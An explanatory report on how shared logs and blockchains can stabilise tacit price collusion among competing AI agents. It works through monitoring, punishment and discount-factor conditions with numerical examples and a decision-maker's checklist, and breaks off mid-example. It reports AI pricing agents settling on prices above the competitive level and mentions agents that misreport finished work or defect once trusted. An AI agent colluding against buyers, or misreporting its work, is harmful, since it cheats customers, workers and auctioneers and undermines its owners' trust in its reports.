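# How shared records can stabilise collusion among competing agents

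## What a shared log does, and who can be harmed by it

A shared log is a record of agents' past actions that several agents can read and none can alter unnoticed. Companies that let AI agents buy, sell and negotiate for them have good reason to want one, because their agent can check how a stranger's agent has behaved before dealing with it. But when the agents on the log compete with each other, it can also help them keep prices high, because each can see whether another has undercut it. Economists explained this effect long before AI agents existed, and most of their evidence comes from human firms.

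Suppose two online shops sell similar headphones, which cost each shop $60 a pair. Each shop has an AI agent that sets its price, and both agents record every sale in a log that both can read. A hundred people buy a pair each week. If the shops compete, the price settles at the competitive price, say $65, where neither shop can gain in a single week by changing only its own price. Each shop sells 50 pairs and makes $250 a week. If both charge $90 and the hundred people still buy, each makes $1,500.

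At $90, either shop can make more money by undercutting the other. A shop that quietly drops to $86 while the other stays at $90 might sell 90 pairs and make $2,340. Economists call this kind of cheating deviation, which means departing from the collusive price or quantity to gain at the other members' expense. Whether it is profitable depends on what happens next. If the second agent finds out and both shops charge $65 the following week, the first shop has gained $840 and then lost $1,250. Finding out is called monitoring, and the week of low prices is the punishment, a response that makes cheating unprofitable.

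Collusion means that competitors hold back from competing, at the expense of buyers or other outsiders, and keep doing so because they expect to be punished if they stop. A group that does this is a cartel. The two agents can collude without ever discussing it, since each may have learned from the log that the other responds to every price cut. Collusion without an explicit agreement is called tacit.

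A high price alone does not prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) defines collusion by its enforcement, not by the price. Suppose both agents charge $90 because they misread demand, and neither would respond if the other cut its price. Buyers still overpay, but there is no cartel, and closing the log would probably not lower the price.

### Monitoring is the main thing a log supplies

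According to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a background note for its competition committee, colluding firms typically need to reach a common understanding, monitor whether everyone keeps to it, and be able to credibly punish anyone who does not. The note credits this framework to the economist George Stigler, whose own article is mostly about monitoring.

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) uses secret price cuts to explain why collusion works in some markets and collapses in others. Every firm would like to share a monopolist's profit, but a member that can secretly undercut the agreed price earns more than by keeping to it. Every cartel therefore has to enforce its price, mainly by detecting cuts. Once the other firms know about a cut, they match it, and it is no longer profitable. A cartel that detects cuts slowly or only occasionally has to settle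 for a price not far above the competitive one, so that members have little to gain by cutting.

Detection is hard because the evidence is mostly circumstantial. A seller notices that customers have left, but customers leave for many reasons. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a game with a die that may be loaded. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds may just be unlucky if they lose 20 out of 50, but will conclude that the die is unfair if they lose 400 out of 1,000. Without a log, the second headphone shop is like the player after 50 rounds. It sold 10 pairs this week instead of 50, and it cannot tell whether the week was slow or a rival cut its price.

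Stigler calculated that if a rival has a 1 per cent chance of hearing about any one secret discount, a seller who gives discounts to 100 customers has a 63 per cent chance of being discovered, and one who gives them to 1,000 is almost certain to be caught. Cartels therefore hold up better against many small buyers than against a few large ones, who can get a private deal. A shared log of what each buyer paid removes most of the large buyers' advantage, because rivals can detect even a single discount.

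Stigler also looked at what happens when rivals pool what they know. In a market with ten sellers and 100 buyers, nine in ten of whom normally return to the same seller, a cheat can raise its sales by about half before any rival watching only its own customers has grounds for suspicion. If the nine rivals combine their information, that figure falls below 30 per cent. But Stigler noted that one of the contributors may be the cheat and may supply false figures. A record that no member can alter unnoticed partly addresses this problem.

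The log also helps with the other two requirements, though less. Past prices and responses to price cuts show each agent what the other is likely to tolerate, so the two can reach a common understanding with less guesswork. The agents still have to punish cheating by cutting their own prices, but the log lets them do so sooner and with fewer mistakes. *Blockchain Disruption and Smart Contracts* (Cong and He, 2017) models these mistakes. Without a blockchain (a ledger that many computers hold and check jointly), each seller in the model sees only its own customers. A seller with no customers in a period cannot tell whether no buyers came or its rival took them all, so price wars break out even when nobody has cheated. Sellers who help verify the ledger's entries know whether buyers came, so they can limit price wars to cases of actual cheating.

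A log can even carry out the punishment if its designers attach smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that execute an agreement automatically. *Collusion by Blockchain and Smart Contracts*, a 2019 article by the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel, describes a hypothetical case in which four companies each pay ten tokens into a common pot. A program shares out the tokens according to how well each company has behaved and makes any company that cheats pay in more.

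### The same promise-keeping can serve members or cheat outsiders

The same mechanisms can serve purposes other than price-fixing. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, recommends making an agent's past conduct visible to those who deal with it. The recommendation is aimed at agents that claim to have finished jobs they never did, or that build up trust and then defect when the stakes are highest. The study also discusses agents that draw on a common resource, such as the water in a reservoir. Each agent gains by taking more, but together they can exhaust the supply. Monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions can prevent this.

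An agent that takes only its share of the water and an agent that keeps headphones at $90 both give up a gain today because the others would notice and respond. The record and the threat work the same way in both cases, and no property of the log distinguishes the good promise from the bad one. The difference is who bears the loss. The water users bear it themselves and keep their reservoir, while the shops' restraint costs their customers $25 a pair, or $2,500 a week, all of which goes to the shops. Reid and colleagues, whose study lists algorithmic collusion among the risks, note that it usually benefits the organisation that deployed the agent, unlike most failures of AI agents. That organisation therefore has little reason to look for it.

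Collusion can harm auctioneers as well as consumers. Bidders who collude agree on who should win, and the others bid too low to win (or too high, where the auctioneer is buying). A bidder cheats by making a serious bid when another is supposed to win. Governments often open sealed bids in public and announce each bidder's name and price. Stigler called this system "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". It rules out secret discounts, short of bribery, so the bidders can monitor one another perfectly. A log of bids that every bidder can read would allow the same monitoring in a private auction.

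Collusion among buyers harms sellers, including workers, whose labour employers compete to hire. If employers agree to hold wages down and their recruiting agents log every wage offer, each employer can see when another cheats by offering more. Schrepel gives a similar example in which three furniture distributors use a blockchain that documents the production chain to coordinate where they buy raw materials, so they can bargain harder with their suppliers.

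In financial markets, collusion harms other traders. Traders who know better than the rest of the market what an asset is worth can collude by holding back their orders, so that the price moves less against them. In the two-trader model that Tran and Yu use, such a cartel earns an eighth more than the same traders would by competing, at the expense of those who trade against them.

### How reading a log differs from watching rivals

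Sellers have always watched each other, and software has made this cheap. The OECD note puts the cost of tracking publicly posted prices at close to zero, so a log may add little where everyone pays the posted price. It adds most where the transaction price, which the buyer pays after discounts, is private. A good log differs from ordinary observation because its entries are verified, complete, quickly recorded and permanent, though real logs have these properties to different degrees.

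Verification matters because an agent's own account of its actions is weak evidence. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that the code that misbehaves also writes the record, and proposes that the service on the other side of each interaction sign a receipt. Stigler similarly wrote that even inspecting a cartel member's accounts gave limited assurance, and that nothing could replace getting the transaction prices from the buyers. A log of receipts signed by customers would give a cartel those prices if rivals could read it. The proposal prevents this by encrypting each receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it.

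Completeness means that an agent cannot show some of its sales and conceal the rest. Schrepel points out that a public blockchain keeps all the entries in one place, where no user can hide any from the others. But a log covers only what agents must write to it. Free delivery, generous credit or a side deal elsewhere can have the same effect as a price cut, and Stigler expected cheats to use such methods. Some logs also omit details of what they record. The log in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposed system for agents from different organisations, records which agent acted, when and with what tool, but replaces the details with a hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. This hides the price but may not hide the cheating, because a sudden jump in one seller's number of sales is a clue.

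The sooner a rival detects a price cut, the less time the cheat has to profit from it. If the second headphone shop needs four weeks to notice the $86 price, the first gains $3,360 before any response, and one week of punishment no longer cancels that gain. In *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a shared log for shopping and payment agents that commits a new batch of entries every 60 seconds by default. A rival with access to the full entries could learn of a discount within minutes of the sale.

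The same proposal describes how to make a log permanent. Software computes a hash of each event, combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes on a public blockchain. Changing an event later also changes the final hash, so it no longer matches the published one and the alteration is exposed. Stigler describes a cartel member who cuts prices and then protests his innocence or blames a disobedient subordinate. An agent cannot use these excuses to deny a signed entry unless someone has stolen the signing key.

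Entries in a permanent record can still be false, though, as a registry system already in use shows. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a proposed standard for public registries in which AI agents record their identities and collect feedback. *AgentValve* (2026), a paper on payment controls for agents, reports that the standard's contracts have been live since January 2026. It cites measurements across three blockchains showing that more than 98 per cent of the feedback entries contain neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. Nobody can quietly erase such entries, but a cartel could learn very little from them about who undercut whom.

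### What openness offers in return

Consumer agencies tend to like transparency, while antitrust authorities tend to distrust it. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2007), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, argue that both can be right because they consider different readers and time spans. Consumer agencies focus on buyers comparing today's offers. If comparison is easy, a shop that charges too much loses its customers, and prices move towards cost. The concern for antitrust authorities is a few firms reading each other's records month after month.

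Shared records have benefits beyond comparison. Overgaard and Møllgaard mention lenders and insurers, who may know little about a new customer's payment or accident history and can avoid bad risks by sharing records. Srivastava describes a purchasing agent that pays a supplier $500,000, and the supplier then says the transaction was unauthorised. Today each side would produce its own logs, which may conflict or have been edited, and an outside auditor would have to trust one of them. A shared record would at least establish what happened and in what order. Reid and colleagues treat a shared, tamper-evident log as a foundation for investigating incidents that involve more than one organisation.

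Openness can also let in new competitors. In Cong and He's model, a newcomer may be honest or a fraud, and buyers who cannot tell the difference stay away. A ledger that reliably records deliveries and triggers payments automatically lets an honest newcomer offer to charge only on delivery and to pay the buyer a little if delivery fails. A fraud never delivers, so it cannot profit from making the same offer. The same ledger also lets established sellers detect each other's cheating, so it is hard to find a technology that helps newcomers enter without also helping established sellers collude.

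Information helps people by reducing uncertainty, but it can also weaken competition, because uncertainty about rivals is part of what keeps people competing. Denmark, for example, published the prices of concrete to increase competition, and the prices rose. According to the OECD note, benefits are more likely when information reaches people outside the group of competitors, such as buyers and investors. A log that only competitors can read therefore needs the strongest justification.

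### Questions for the decision-maker

Whoever must approve a log, or judge one that exists, can take the questions in this order.

1. Do any of the agents on the log compete with each other, and who would pay if they stopped? If none compete, the danger described here does not arise.
2. How much sooner, and how much more surely, would an agent learn of a rival's price cut than it does now, and would that make cheating unprofitable? The answer is more often yes with few sellers, similar products and steady demand.
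3. Would the log also attract new sellers, or help buyers enough to weaken a cartel?
4. What happened to prices in comparable markets when sellers' prices became visible?
5. Do these particular agents punish price cuts when they see them?
6. What must the log contain to serve its legitimate purpose, how old can the entries be before release, and who needs to read them? Entries about future plans call for more suspicion than entries about past sales.
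7. Does competition law allow the exchange?
8. Who outside the group will check the log for signs of collusion, and how?

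## Calculating whether a log makes cheating unprofitable

Whether cheating pays depends on how many sellers share the market, how soon the others respond, and how much the cheater values later profit. A log mostly changes how soon the others respond, and a calculation can show when that is enough to make a cartel possible.

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a seller cares about later profit. At δ = 0.9, a seller values $100 next period as much as $90 now, and $100 in the period after that as much as $81. Sellers discount the future because money earns interest and because the market may change or disappear before the profit arrives. The owner of an AI agent can also choose how patient to make it. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote a discount factor into the instructions of language models that competed on price.

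### The longest delay a cartel can tolerate

Suppose n sellers offer the same good at the same cost, and buyers always choose the cheapest. If the sellers compete, the price falls to cost and nobody makes a profit. If they collude, they make a total profit of π each period and each gets π/n. A seller that never cheats expects

(π/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (π/n) / (1 − δ).

A cheat charges a cent less than the others, takes every customer and makes almost the whole of π. This lasts for L periods, until the others find out and sell at cost for ever after. (L = 1 means that they respond in the very next period.) The cheat expects

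π × (1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) = π × (1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ).

Cheating does not pay if the first sum is at least as large as the second. After cancelling π and 1 − δ, this leaves 1/n ≥ 1 − δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The left-hand side is the weight a cheating seller gives to the first period of punishment. The right-hand side is its rivals' market share, which it can take by cheating. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues derive the condition for any number of sellers who respond at once and for two sellers who respond late in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (2003), a report for the European Commission.

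Two sellers need δ^L to be at least 0.5. If δ = 0.9, they can tolerate a lag of up to six periods, since 0.9^6 is 0.531 and 0.9^7 is 0.478. Four sellers need 0.75, so they can tolerate a lag of up to two periods, since 0.9^2 is 0.81 and 0.9^3 is 0.729. Ten sellers need 0.9, which they only just reach if they respond in the next period, and eleven cannot collude even then.

| Sellers | δ^L must be at least | Longest lag at δ = 0.9 | Lowest δ with a lag of 4 | Lowest δ with a lag of 1 |
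|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 periods | 0.841 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 2 periods | 0.931 | 0.750 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 period | 0.974 | 0.900 |

A faster log matters when it shortens the lag from above the limit to below it. If four sellers with δ = 0.9 take four periods to notice a price cut, each gains by cheating and the high price collapses. If a log lets them respond in the next period, none gains by cheating and the high price can hold. Two sellers with the same four-period lag could already collude without the log, and eleven sellers could not collude even with it.

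These results depend heavily on the length of a period. A δ of 0.9 corresponds to interest of about 11 per cent per period, which is plausible for a year but far too high for a week. A firm that discounts only because of interest at 10 per cent a year has a weekly δ of about 0.998. Two such firms could tolerate a lag of more than seven years, and ten could tolerate about 57 weeks, so on these figures almost any cartel would survive without a log.

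Real sellers have other reasons to discount future profits. Suppose there is also a 5 per cent chance each week that the market ends, perhaps because the customer moves to another platform. The weekly δ drops to about 0.948, and the longest tolerable lag becomes 13 weeks for two sellers, five weeks for four sellers and one week for ten. Anyone judging a log should therefore try several values of δ rather than rely on the interest rate alone. A log may also raise δ, because if an owner replaces its agent, the new one can read the record and continue any punishment the old one began.

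L includes both the time rivals take to detect cheating and the time before they can respond. Ivaldi and colleagues show that setting prices for several periods at a time has the same effect as a delay in detection, so a log with entries every minute adds little if sellers sign annual contracts. Infrequent sales have a similar effect. The US government has used this to break up collusion among vaccine makers by buying in bulk, which made each contract worth more to a cheat and delayed the next chance to punish it.

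Most cheats do not take the whole market, and most competitors make some profit. Overgaard and Møllgaard give a version of the condition that allows for both. Let g be the extra profit per period from cheating, and d the profit per period that a seller loses when collusion gives way to competition. Cheating does not pay if

δ^L ≥ g / (g + d).

For the headphone shops, g was $840 a week ($2,340 less $1,500) and d was $1,250 ($1,500 less $250). The right-hand side is 840/2,090, or 0.402. At a weekly δ of 0.9, the two shops could tolerate a lag of eight weeks, compared with six for sellers of identical goods, because a shop that cheats leaves its rival some customers.

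A faster log also lets a cartel deter cheating with milder threats. The second shop can deter the first by threatening one week of $65 prices if it responds after a week, but it has to threaten five weeks if it takes four weeks to respond.

The effect of a log can also spread to markets that it does not cover. In the lecture notes *Dynamic oligopoly theory*, Nilssen considers two firms that meet in one market every period and in another every second period. Collusion in the slower market alone requires a δ of at least 0.71. If cheating in either market is punished in both, a δ of 0.59 is enough to sustain collusion in both, because the threat of punishment in the faster market is more than enough to deter cheating there and the excess helps deter cheating in the slower one. Two agents whose prices for one product appear in a log could use it to keep up the price of another product they both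 sell.

### When rivals may miss the price cut

Some price cuts never come to light. Suppose a rival detects any one cut with probability ρ, and a cut that it misses stays hidden for good. Overgaard and Møllgaard and Keppo and colleagues derive the same condition for this case:

δ ≥ g / (g + ρd).

With n equal sellers of one good and δ = 0.9, this means ρ must be at least (n − 1)/9. Two sellers need a one-in-nine chance of catching each cut, four need a one-in-three chance, and ten must catch every cut. Small cartels can therefore rely on rumours and customer complaints, while large ones need a nearly complete record.

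Whether an agent profits from cheating depends on its rival's ρ. If only one agent can read the log, that agent can cheat safely because its rival cannot see its price cuts. The other agent knows that its rival will see any cuts it makes, but it has no reason to hold back if the rival will not.

Keppo and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents built on a small open-source language model, in markets lasting up to 1,000 periods. When both agents were patient and could see each other's past prices, they settled at an average of $1.80, 22 per cent above the competitive price of $1.47. When one agent could no longer see its rival's prices, the average was $1.58, or 7 per cent above. This fits the theory, although each figure comes from only ten runs. The researchers did not test a pair in which neither agent could see the other's prices, so their result is evidence about unequal access and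 weaker evidence about closing a log to everyone.

### Why price wars break out when nobody has cheated

The calculation so far assumes that sellers don't mistake weak demand for a rival's price cut. Without a log, a seller may see only that its own sales have fallen, which either could cause.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how a cartel can survive this uncertainty. The sellers in their model choose how much to produce, and each sees the market price but not the others' output. The price drops when a member produces too much, but also when demand is weak. The members agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all produce the competitive quantity for a fixed time, then restrict output again.

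In this model no member ever cheats, and the members know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They still start the wars, and lose profit each time, because if low prices went unpunished, each member would have a reason to overproduce and blame weak demand.

Green and Porter illustrate this with an imaginary trade association that sends its members price data every week. If each normal week has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting a price war, and a war lasts ten weeks, the industry has about one a year. They note that these figures are close to Porter's estimates for the American railway freight cartel of the 1880s. Green and Porter showed that a working cartel can produce repeated price wars, which observers had often taken as proof that collusion kept failing and that authorities had no need to step in.

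The economist Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook has a simpler version in which sellers choose prices, and Nilssen sets out its steps. Two sellers offer the same good and have the same costs. In each period, there is a probability α that no buyers come. Otherwise, buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match. The sellers set their prices before they know whether buyers will come, and each sees only its own sales.

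The two sellers charge the monopoly price until one of them has a period without sales. Then both sell at cost for T periods and return to the monopoly price. Both always know when to start this price war. If no buyers came, neither seller had any sales, and if one seller undercut the other, the cheat knows that its rival sold nothing.

Now let π be the monopoly profit in a period with buyers, V the value of a seller's present and future profits while the sellers are colluding, and W their value at the start of a war. A war brings no profit for T periods and then collusion resumes, so W = δ^T × V. While they collude, buyers come with probability 1 − α and each seller earns half of π. Otherwise a war starts next period. This gives

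V = (1 − α)(π/2 + δV) + αδW.

A seller that undercuts earns all of π if buyers come, and a war starts next period whether they come or not. Its value is

(1 − α)π + δW.

Cheating does not pay if V is at least this large. Subtracting one expression from the other and dividing by 1 − α leaves

δ(V − W) ≥ π/2.

The right-hand side is the extra half of the market that the cheat takes, and the left-hand side is what it loses by starting a war. Replacing W with δ^T × V in the equation for V, and solving it, gives

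V = (1 − α)(π/2) / (1 − (1 − α)δ − αδ^(T+1)).

Putting this value into the no-cheating condition, multiplying out and collecting terms gives the final result:

2(1 − α)δ + (2α − 1)δ^(T+1) ≥ 1.

If α is below one half, the second term is negative and approaches zero as T grows, so longer price wars make the condition easier to meet. If a price war never ends, only the first term remains, and collusion requires δ ≥ 1/(2(1 − α)). If buyers stay away half the time or more, no δ below 1 is high enough, so the two sellers cannot collude however patient they are.

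Suppose buyers stay away one period in five, so α = 0.2, and δ is 0.9. The condition becomes 1.44 − 0.6 × 0.9^(T+1) ≥ 1. The left side is 0.954 for a war of one period, which is too low, and 1.003 for a war of two, which is just enough. The sellers choose the shortest war that meets the condition, because they suffer from it too. With T = 2, V is 0.4π/(1 − 0.72 − 0.1458), or about 2.98 times the monopoly profit of one period.

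On average the sellers collude for five periods, including the one without buyers, and then fight a price war for two. Two buyers in seven therefore get the good at cost, only because the sellers are uncertain about each other.

### What a log of sales or prices changes

If the two sellers have a log that shows every sale at the end of each period, a seller without sales can check whether its rival had any. If neither did, there were no buyers, and neither seller needs to punish the other. If the rival had some, it cheated, and the sellers can respond with permanent competition. Threatening this costs them nothing as long as nobody cheats.

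Without accidental price wars, V is (1 − α)(π/2)/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, this is 0.4π/0.1, or 4π. The log makes collusion about a third more valuable to each seller, and buyers who used to get the good at cost during a price war now pay the monopoly price.

Collusion also becomes possible for less patient sellers. A cheat that finds buyers gains π/2 and loses all its later profit, so it holds back if δV ≥ π/2. Substituting V gives δ(1 − α) ≥ 1 − δ, or

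δ ≥ 1/(2 − α).

At α = 0.2 this is 1/1.8, or about 0.556. Without a log it was 1/1.6, or 0.625.

A log of prices goes further if the sellers set their prices before they know whether buyers will come. A log of sales exposes a price cut only if somebody buys. If nobody does, the cut leaves no trace and the cheat can try again. A log of prices exposes it in both cases, so the cheat expects to gain (1 − α)π once and nothing afterwards. The condition is then

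(1 − α)(π/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ (1 − α)π,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, the same as in a market where buyers always come.

| Two sellers, α = 0.2 | Lowest δ that sustains collusion | Value to each seller at δ = 0.9 | Share of periods at war at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 0.625 | 2.98π | 2 in 7 |
| Log of sales | 0.556 | 4π | none |
| Log of prices, set before demand is known | 0.500 | 4π | none |

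The harm from a log therefore depends on how patient the sellers are. At δ = 0.9 the cartel already exists without a log, and adding one removes its price wars. At δ = 0.6 there is no cartel without a log, but either kind of log creates one, while below δ = 0.5 there is no cartel even with a log.

The timing of prices matters too. An agent that negotiates with a particular buyer knows the buyer is there before it names a price, so it never cuts its price when there is no buyer. A log of prices therefore helps its rivals no more than a log of sales, and the limit is 0.556 for both.

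A log makes the most difference when demand is erratic. If buyers stay away in 40 per cent of periods, the limit is 0.833 without a log, 0.625 with a log of sales and 0.5 with a log of prices. If they stay away in only 2 per cent, the limits are 0.510, 0.505 and 0.5, so a log hardly matters.

The number of sellers makes a larger difference. With n sellers and endless price wars, collusion requires δ to be at least (1 − 1/n)/(1 − α) without a log and (n − 1)/(n − α) with a log of sales. At δ = 0.9 and α = 0.2, at most three sellers can collude without a log, eight with a log of sales, and ten with a log of prices. An approver may therefore be wrong to conclude that nine or ten competitors are too many for a cartel if the log records prices rather than sales.

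Demand that rises and falls without vanishing creates a different problem. If sellers see that demand is high before they set their prices, cheating is especially tempting, because it yields more profit now and the punishment will come later, when demand is lower on average. Ivaldi and colleagues calculate that if demand is 50 per cent above average half the time and 50 per cent below it the other half, two sellers need a δ of at least 0.6 to hold the monopoly price throughout. Less patient sellers can still collude by charging less when demand is high.

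Software can learn this pattern. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) studies simulated sellers that use Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error how profitable each price is in each situation. It reports that the sellers cut their prices almost to the competitive level when demand was high and kept them up when it was low. They did this only if both could see the changes in demand. If one could not, it would mistake the other's low prices for cheating, and price wars would follow at every level of demand. A log that shows total demand to all sellers can therefore help a cartel even if it shows no individual prices, because the sellers can recognise when a price cut is part of the pattern.

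### When the same ledger also lets in a newcomer

Cong and He (*Review of Financial Studies*, 2019) weigh the harm from easier collusion against the benefit of letting in honest newcomers. Their blockchain model starts from much the same market as Tirole's. If the sellers are equal, Cong and He's condition for collusion with a blockchain reduces to the one above for a log of sales, and their condition without a blockchain reduces to the one for no log.

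The model adds differences in quality, meaning the chance that an honest seller delivers. A newcomer who may be a fraud faces two established sellers whom buyers trust. Each seller draws a new quality every period, and everyone can see it. A successful delivery is worth $1 to the buyer.

Suppose quality varies evenly between 0.8 and 1, and buyers think there is a 70 per cent chance that the newcomer is honest. Without the blockchain, buyers have to pay in advance, so they treat even a newcomer of quality 1 as a seller of quality 0.7. Every established seller has a quality of at least 0.8, so the newcomer never enters. With the blockchain, buyers can pay on delivery, and an honest newcomer wins customers whenever its quality is the highest.

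If all the sellers compete, the best seller wins each sale, but it has to offer the buyer as good a deal as the second-best seller could offer at cost. Buyers therefore gain the difference between the second-best quality and the cost of production. If that cost is 50 cents, the gain averages 36.7 cents with two sellers and 40 cents with three.

Collusion reverses the result. Encrypting the ledger's entries does not prevent collusion, because a seller that is asked to verify a sale still learns that buyers came. Asking only a few randomly chosen participants to verify each sale barely helps. If a seller has a 1 per cent chance of being asked about any one sale, and there are 500 sales in a period, it has a more than 99 per cent chance of being asked about at least one. To stop sellers from learning that buyers came, the designers would have to keep them out of the record-keeping altogether.

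The table applies the model to these qualities and costs, with δ = 0.9 and α = 0.2 as before. Without the ledger, the two established sellers split the buyers equally, charge them the full value of the service, and need wars that last four periods. With the ledger, three sellers collude, and the best one serves every buyer and charges the full value. The figures are averages over the periods in which buyers come.

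| | Buyers' gain | Sellers' profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers compete, no ledger | 36.7¢ | 6.7¢ | 43.3¢ |
| Two sellers collude, no ledger | 16.3¢ | 25.2¢ | 41.5¢ |
| Three sellers compete, with ledger | 40.0¢ | 5.0¢ | 45.0¢ |
| Three sellers collude, with ledger | 0¢ | 45.0¢ | 45.0¢ |

The ledger raises the total in both cases, because a third seller makes it more likely that somebody offers high quality. But buyers with the ledger get either the best outcome in the table or the worst. When sellers collude without a ledger, buyers get 16.3 cents on average, all from price wars. The ledger eliminates these wars, so colluding sellers can keep everything.

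Cong and He prove this more generally. If the sellers are patient enough, a public blockchain preserves every outcome for buyers that was possible before and adds some better and some worse ones. The theory does not predict which will occur. In the sellers' best outcome, total welfare is higher than without the blockchain, but buyers are worse off than in any outcome without it.

The newcomer may also join the cartel. Cong and He show that if buyers come less than half the time, two established sellers cannot collude without the blockchain, however patient they are. With it, they can collude if they are patient enough, and so can a larger group that includes newcomers. The number of new sellers is therefore poor evidence that a ledger has increased competition.

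A ledger that only the established sellers can use is worse for buyers than a public one. Cong and He find that it lowers the δ needed for collusion in the same way but gives a newcomer no means of proving its honesty, so buyers gain nothing from it in the model. The sellers could also attach a contract that automatically takes all the profit of any member that serves every buyer. This would sustain collusion at any δ because the penalty takes effect at once. However, the contract would leave written evidence of a cartel, so Cong and He worry more about collusion that doesn't need one.

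The benefit from entry also depends on how accurately the ledger records deliveries. If it sometimes records a failure as a success, a fraud can occasionally get paid, and an honest newcomer has to promise a larger refund for failed deliveries to distinguish itself from frauds. By Cong and He's formula, a newcomer with costs of 50 cents that can afford to lose another 50 cents on a sale needs the ledger to be right at least 67 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent if it can afford to lose only 10 cents. As the records get less accurate, the ledger therefore stops helping the sellers with the least money to lose first, although they need it most.

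### What the calculations assume

Most of the formulas assume equal sellers. In practice, whether the cartel holds depends on the seller with the most to gain from cheating, usually the smallest or the least patient. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if two sellers of one good have unequal shares, δ must be at least 1 minus the smaller share for collusion to hold. A seller with a fifth of the market therefore needs a δ of at least 0.8, compared with 0.5 for a seller with half. Impatience has a similar effect. When Keppo and colleagues paired a patient agent with one that cared only about the current period, prices settled 10 per cent above the competitive level, compared with 22 per cent for two patient agents.

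Except in Cong and He's model, the calculations also assume that no new sellers enter and the market stays the same size. Entry makes collusion harder because it threatens the future profits that deter sellers from cheating. If there is a 20 per cent chance in each future period that an entrant forces the price down to cost, Ivaldi and colleagues' formula raises the lowest δ at which two sellers can sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.556. Growth makes collusion easier, provided that it does not attract new competitors. In a market that grows by 5 per cent each period, sellers with a δ of 0.9 behave as if it were 0.945.

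A known end date would rule out collusion between sellers of identical goods. In the last period nobody can punish a cheat, so both sellers compete. Since they will compete then anyway, cheating in the period before can't be punished either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. A pilot project that both agents know will close on a fixed day is therefore safer in theory than one with no end date.

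If the condition holds, collusion is possible but not guaranteed, because the theory equally allows the sellers to compete in every period. To collude, they still need a common understanding of which price to charge and what counts as cheating. Better information does not always help them, because in some markets it makes cheating more tempting.

A failed condition does not always rule out collusion. With identical goods, sellers can hold either any price up to the monopoly price or none at all. But Keppo and colleagues show that when goods differ, as the headphone shops' do, a lower collusive price makes cheating less tempting. Shops that cannot hold $90 may still be able to hold $75, so the calculation has to cover a range of prices.

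The sellers in these models work out the consequences of every move, and AI agents may not. Keppo and colleagues never told their agents to punish price cuts, but changes in patience and in access to prices still moved the results in the direction the theory predicts. The main findings also held for GPT-5-mini, a more capable model. Adding sellers had a less regular effect. With three agents, prices were 36 per cent above the two-seller competitive price, which was higher than with two agents. They were 11 per cent above it with four agents and 3 per cent above it with five. The formulas can show that a group of agents would have reason to collude, but they are poor at predicting how high its prices would go.

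## Checking whether openness would weaken the cartel

In the calculations so far, better information helps a cartel. Yet several large cartels worked to keep their members from seeing one another's sales figures. Economists have since explained why a cartel might do this, and their reasoning also shows when an open log could make collusion harder.

### Why extra detail normally does a cartel no harm

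Kandori (1992) proved in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that players can sustain a wider range of outcomes when they get a more precise signal of each other's actions. One signal is more precise than another if someone could produce the vaguer one from it by leaving out detail or adding noise.

Suppose one log shows only whether each headphone shop charged more or less than $80, and another shows the exact price. Any arrangement that works with the first log also works with the second, since the agents can agree to ignore everything except whether the price was above $80. Neither agent gains by using the exact prices anyway, because the other still responds only to whether the price was above $80.

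This holds only if the agents act solely on what they can all see. Agents that share a log usually also act on things only they know, such as how busy their own customers have been. Exact log entries then give clues about what a rival knows and will do next, and nobody can stop an agent that is considering cheating from using them. Private knowledge can also help players. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that players who all see the same signal can sometimes do better by also taking account of their own past actions.

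### What a cheat can learn from rivals' sales

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) separates three effects of giving colluding firms more information. The information makes cheating easier to detect and helps the cartel fit its prices to current demand. But it also helps a firm choose when, where and at what price to cheat.

Being able to choose when to cheat can matter a good deal. The two sellers in the previous section, who could see demand rise and fall, needed a δ of 0.6 to hold the monopoly price. If they could not tell in advance whether demand would be high or low, and the monopoly price was the same either way, a δ of 0.5 would be enough, because a seller could not wait for high demand before cheating and would have to expect average demand.

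A cheating firm can gain in the same way from a rival's past sales if the cartel has divided the market by region or customer. In the choline chloride cartel, for example, European and North American producers agreed to leave each other's regions.

Suppose the headphone shops do this. One sells only in the north, where 100 people buy a pair every week. The other sells only in the south, where 150 people buy a pair in a busy week and 50 in a quiet one. Each week in the south has an 80 per cent chance of being like the week before. Both shops pay $60 a pair and charge $90, so each makes an average of $3,000 a week.

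If the northern shop starts selling in the south for a cent less than $90, it takes every customer there. The southern shop notices at once because it has no customers left, and from the following week both shops sell at cost everywhere. Without a log, the northern shop expects to gain 100 southern customers and $3,000, whichever week it chooses. With a log of the southern shop's sales, it can wait until the south has had a busy week. It then expects 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 50 = 130 customers and a gain of $3,900.

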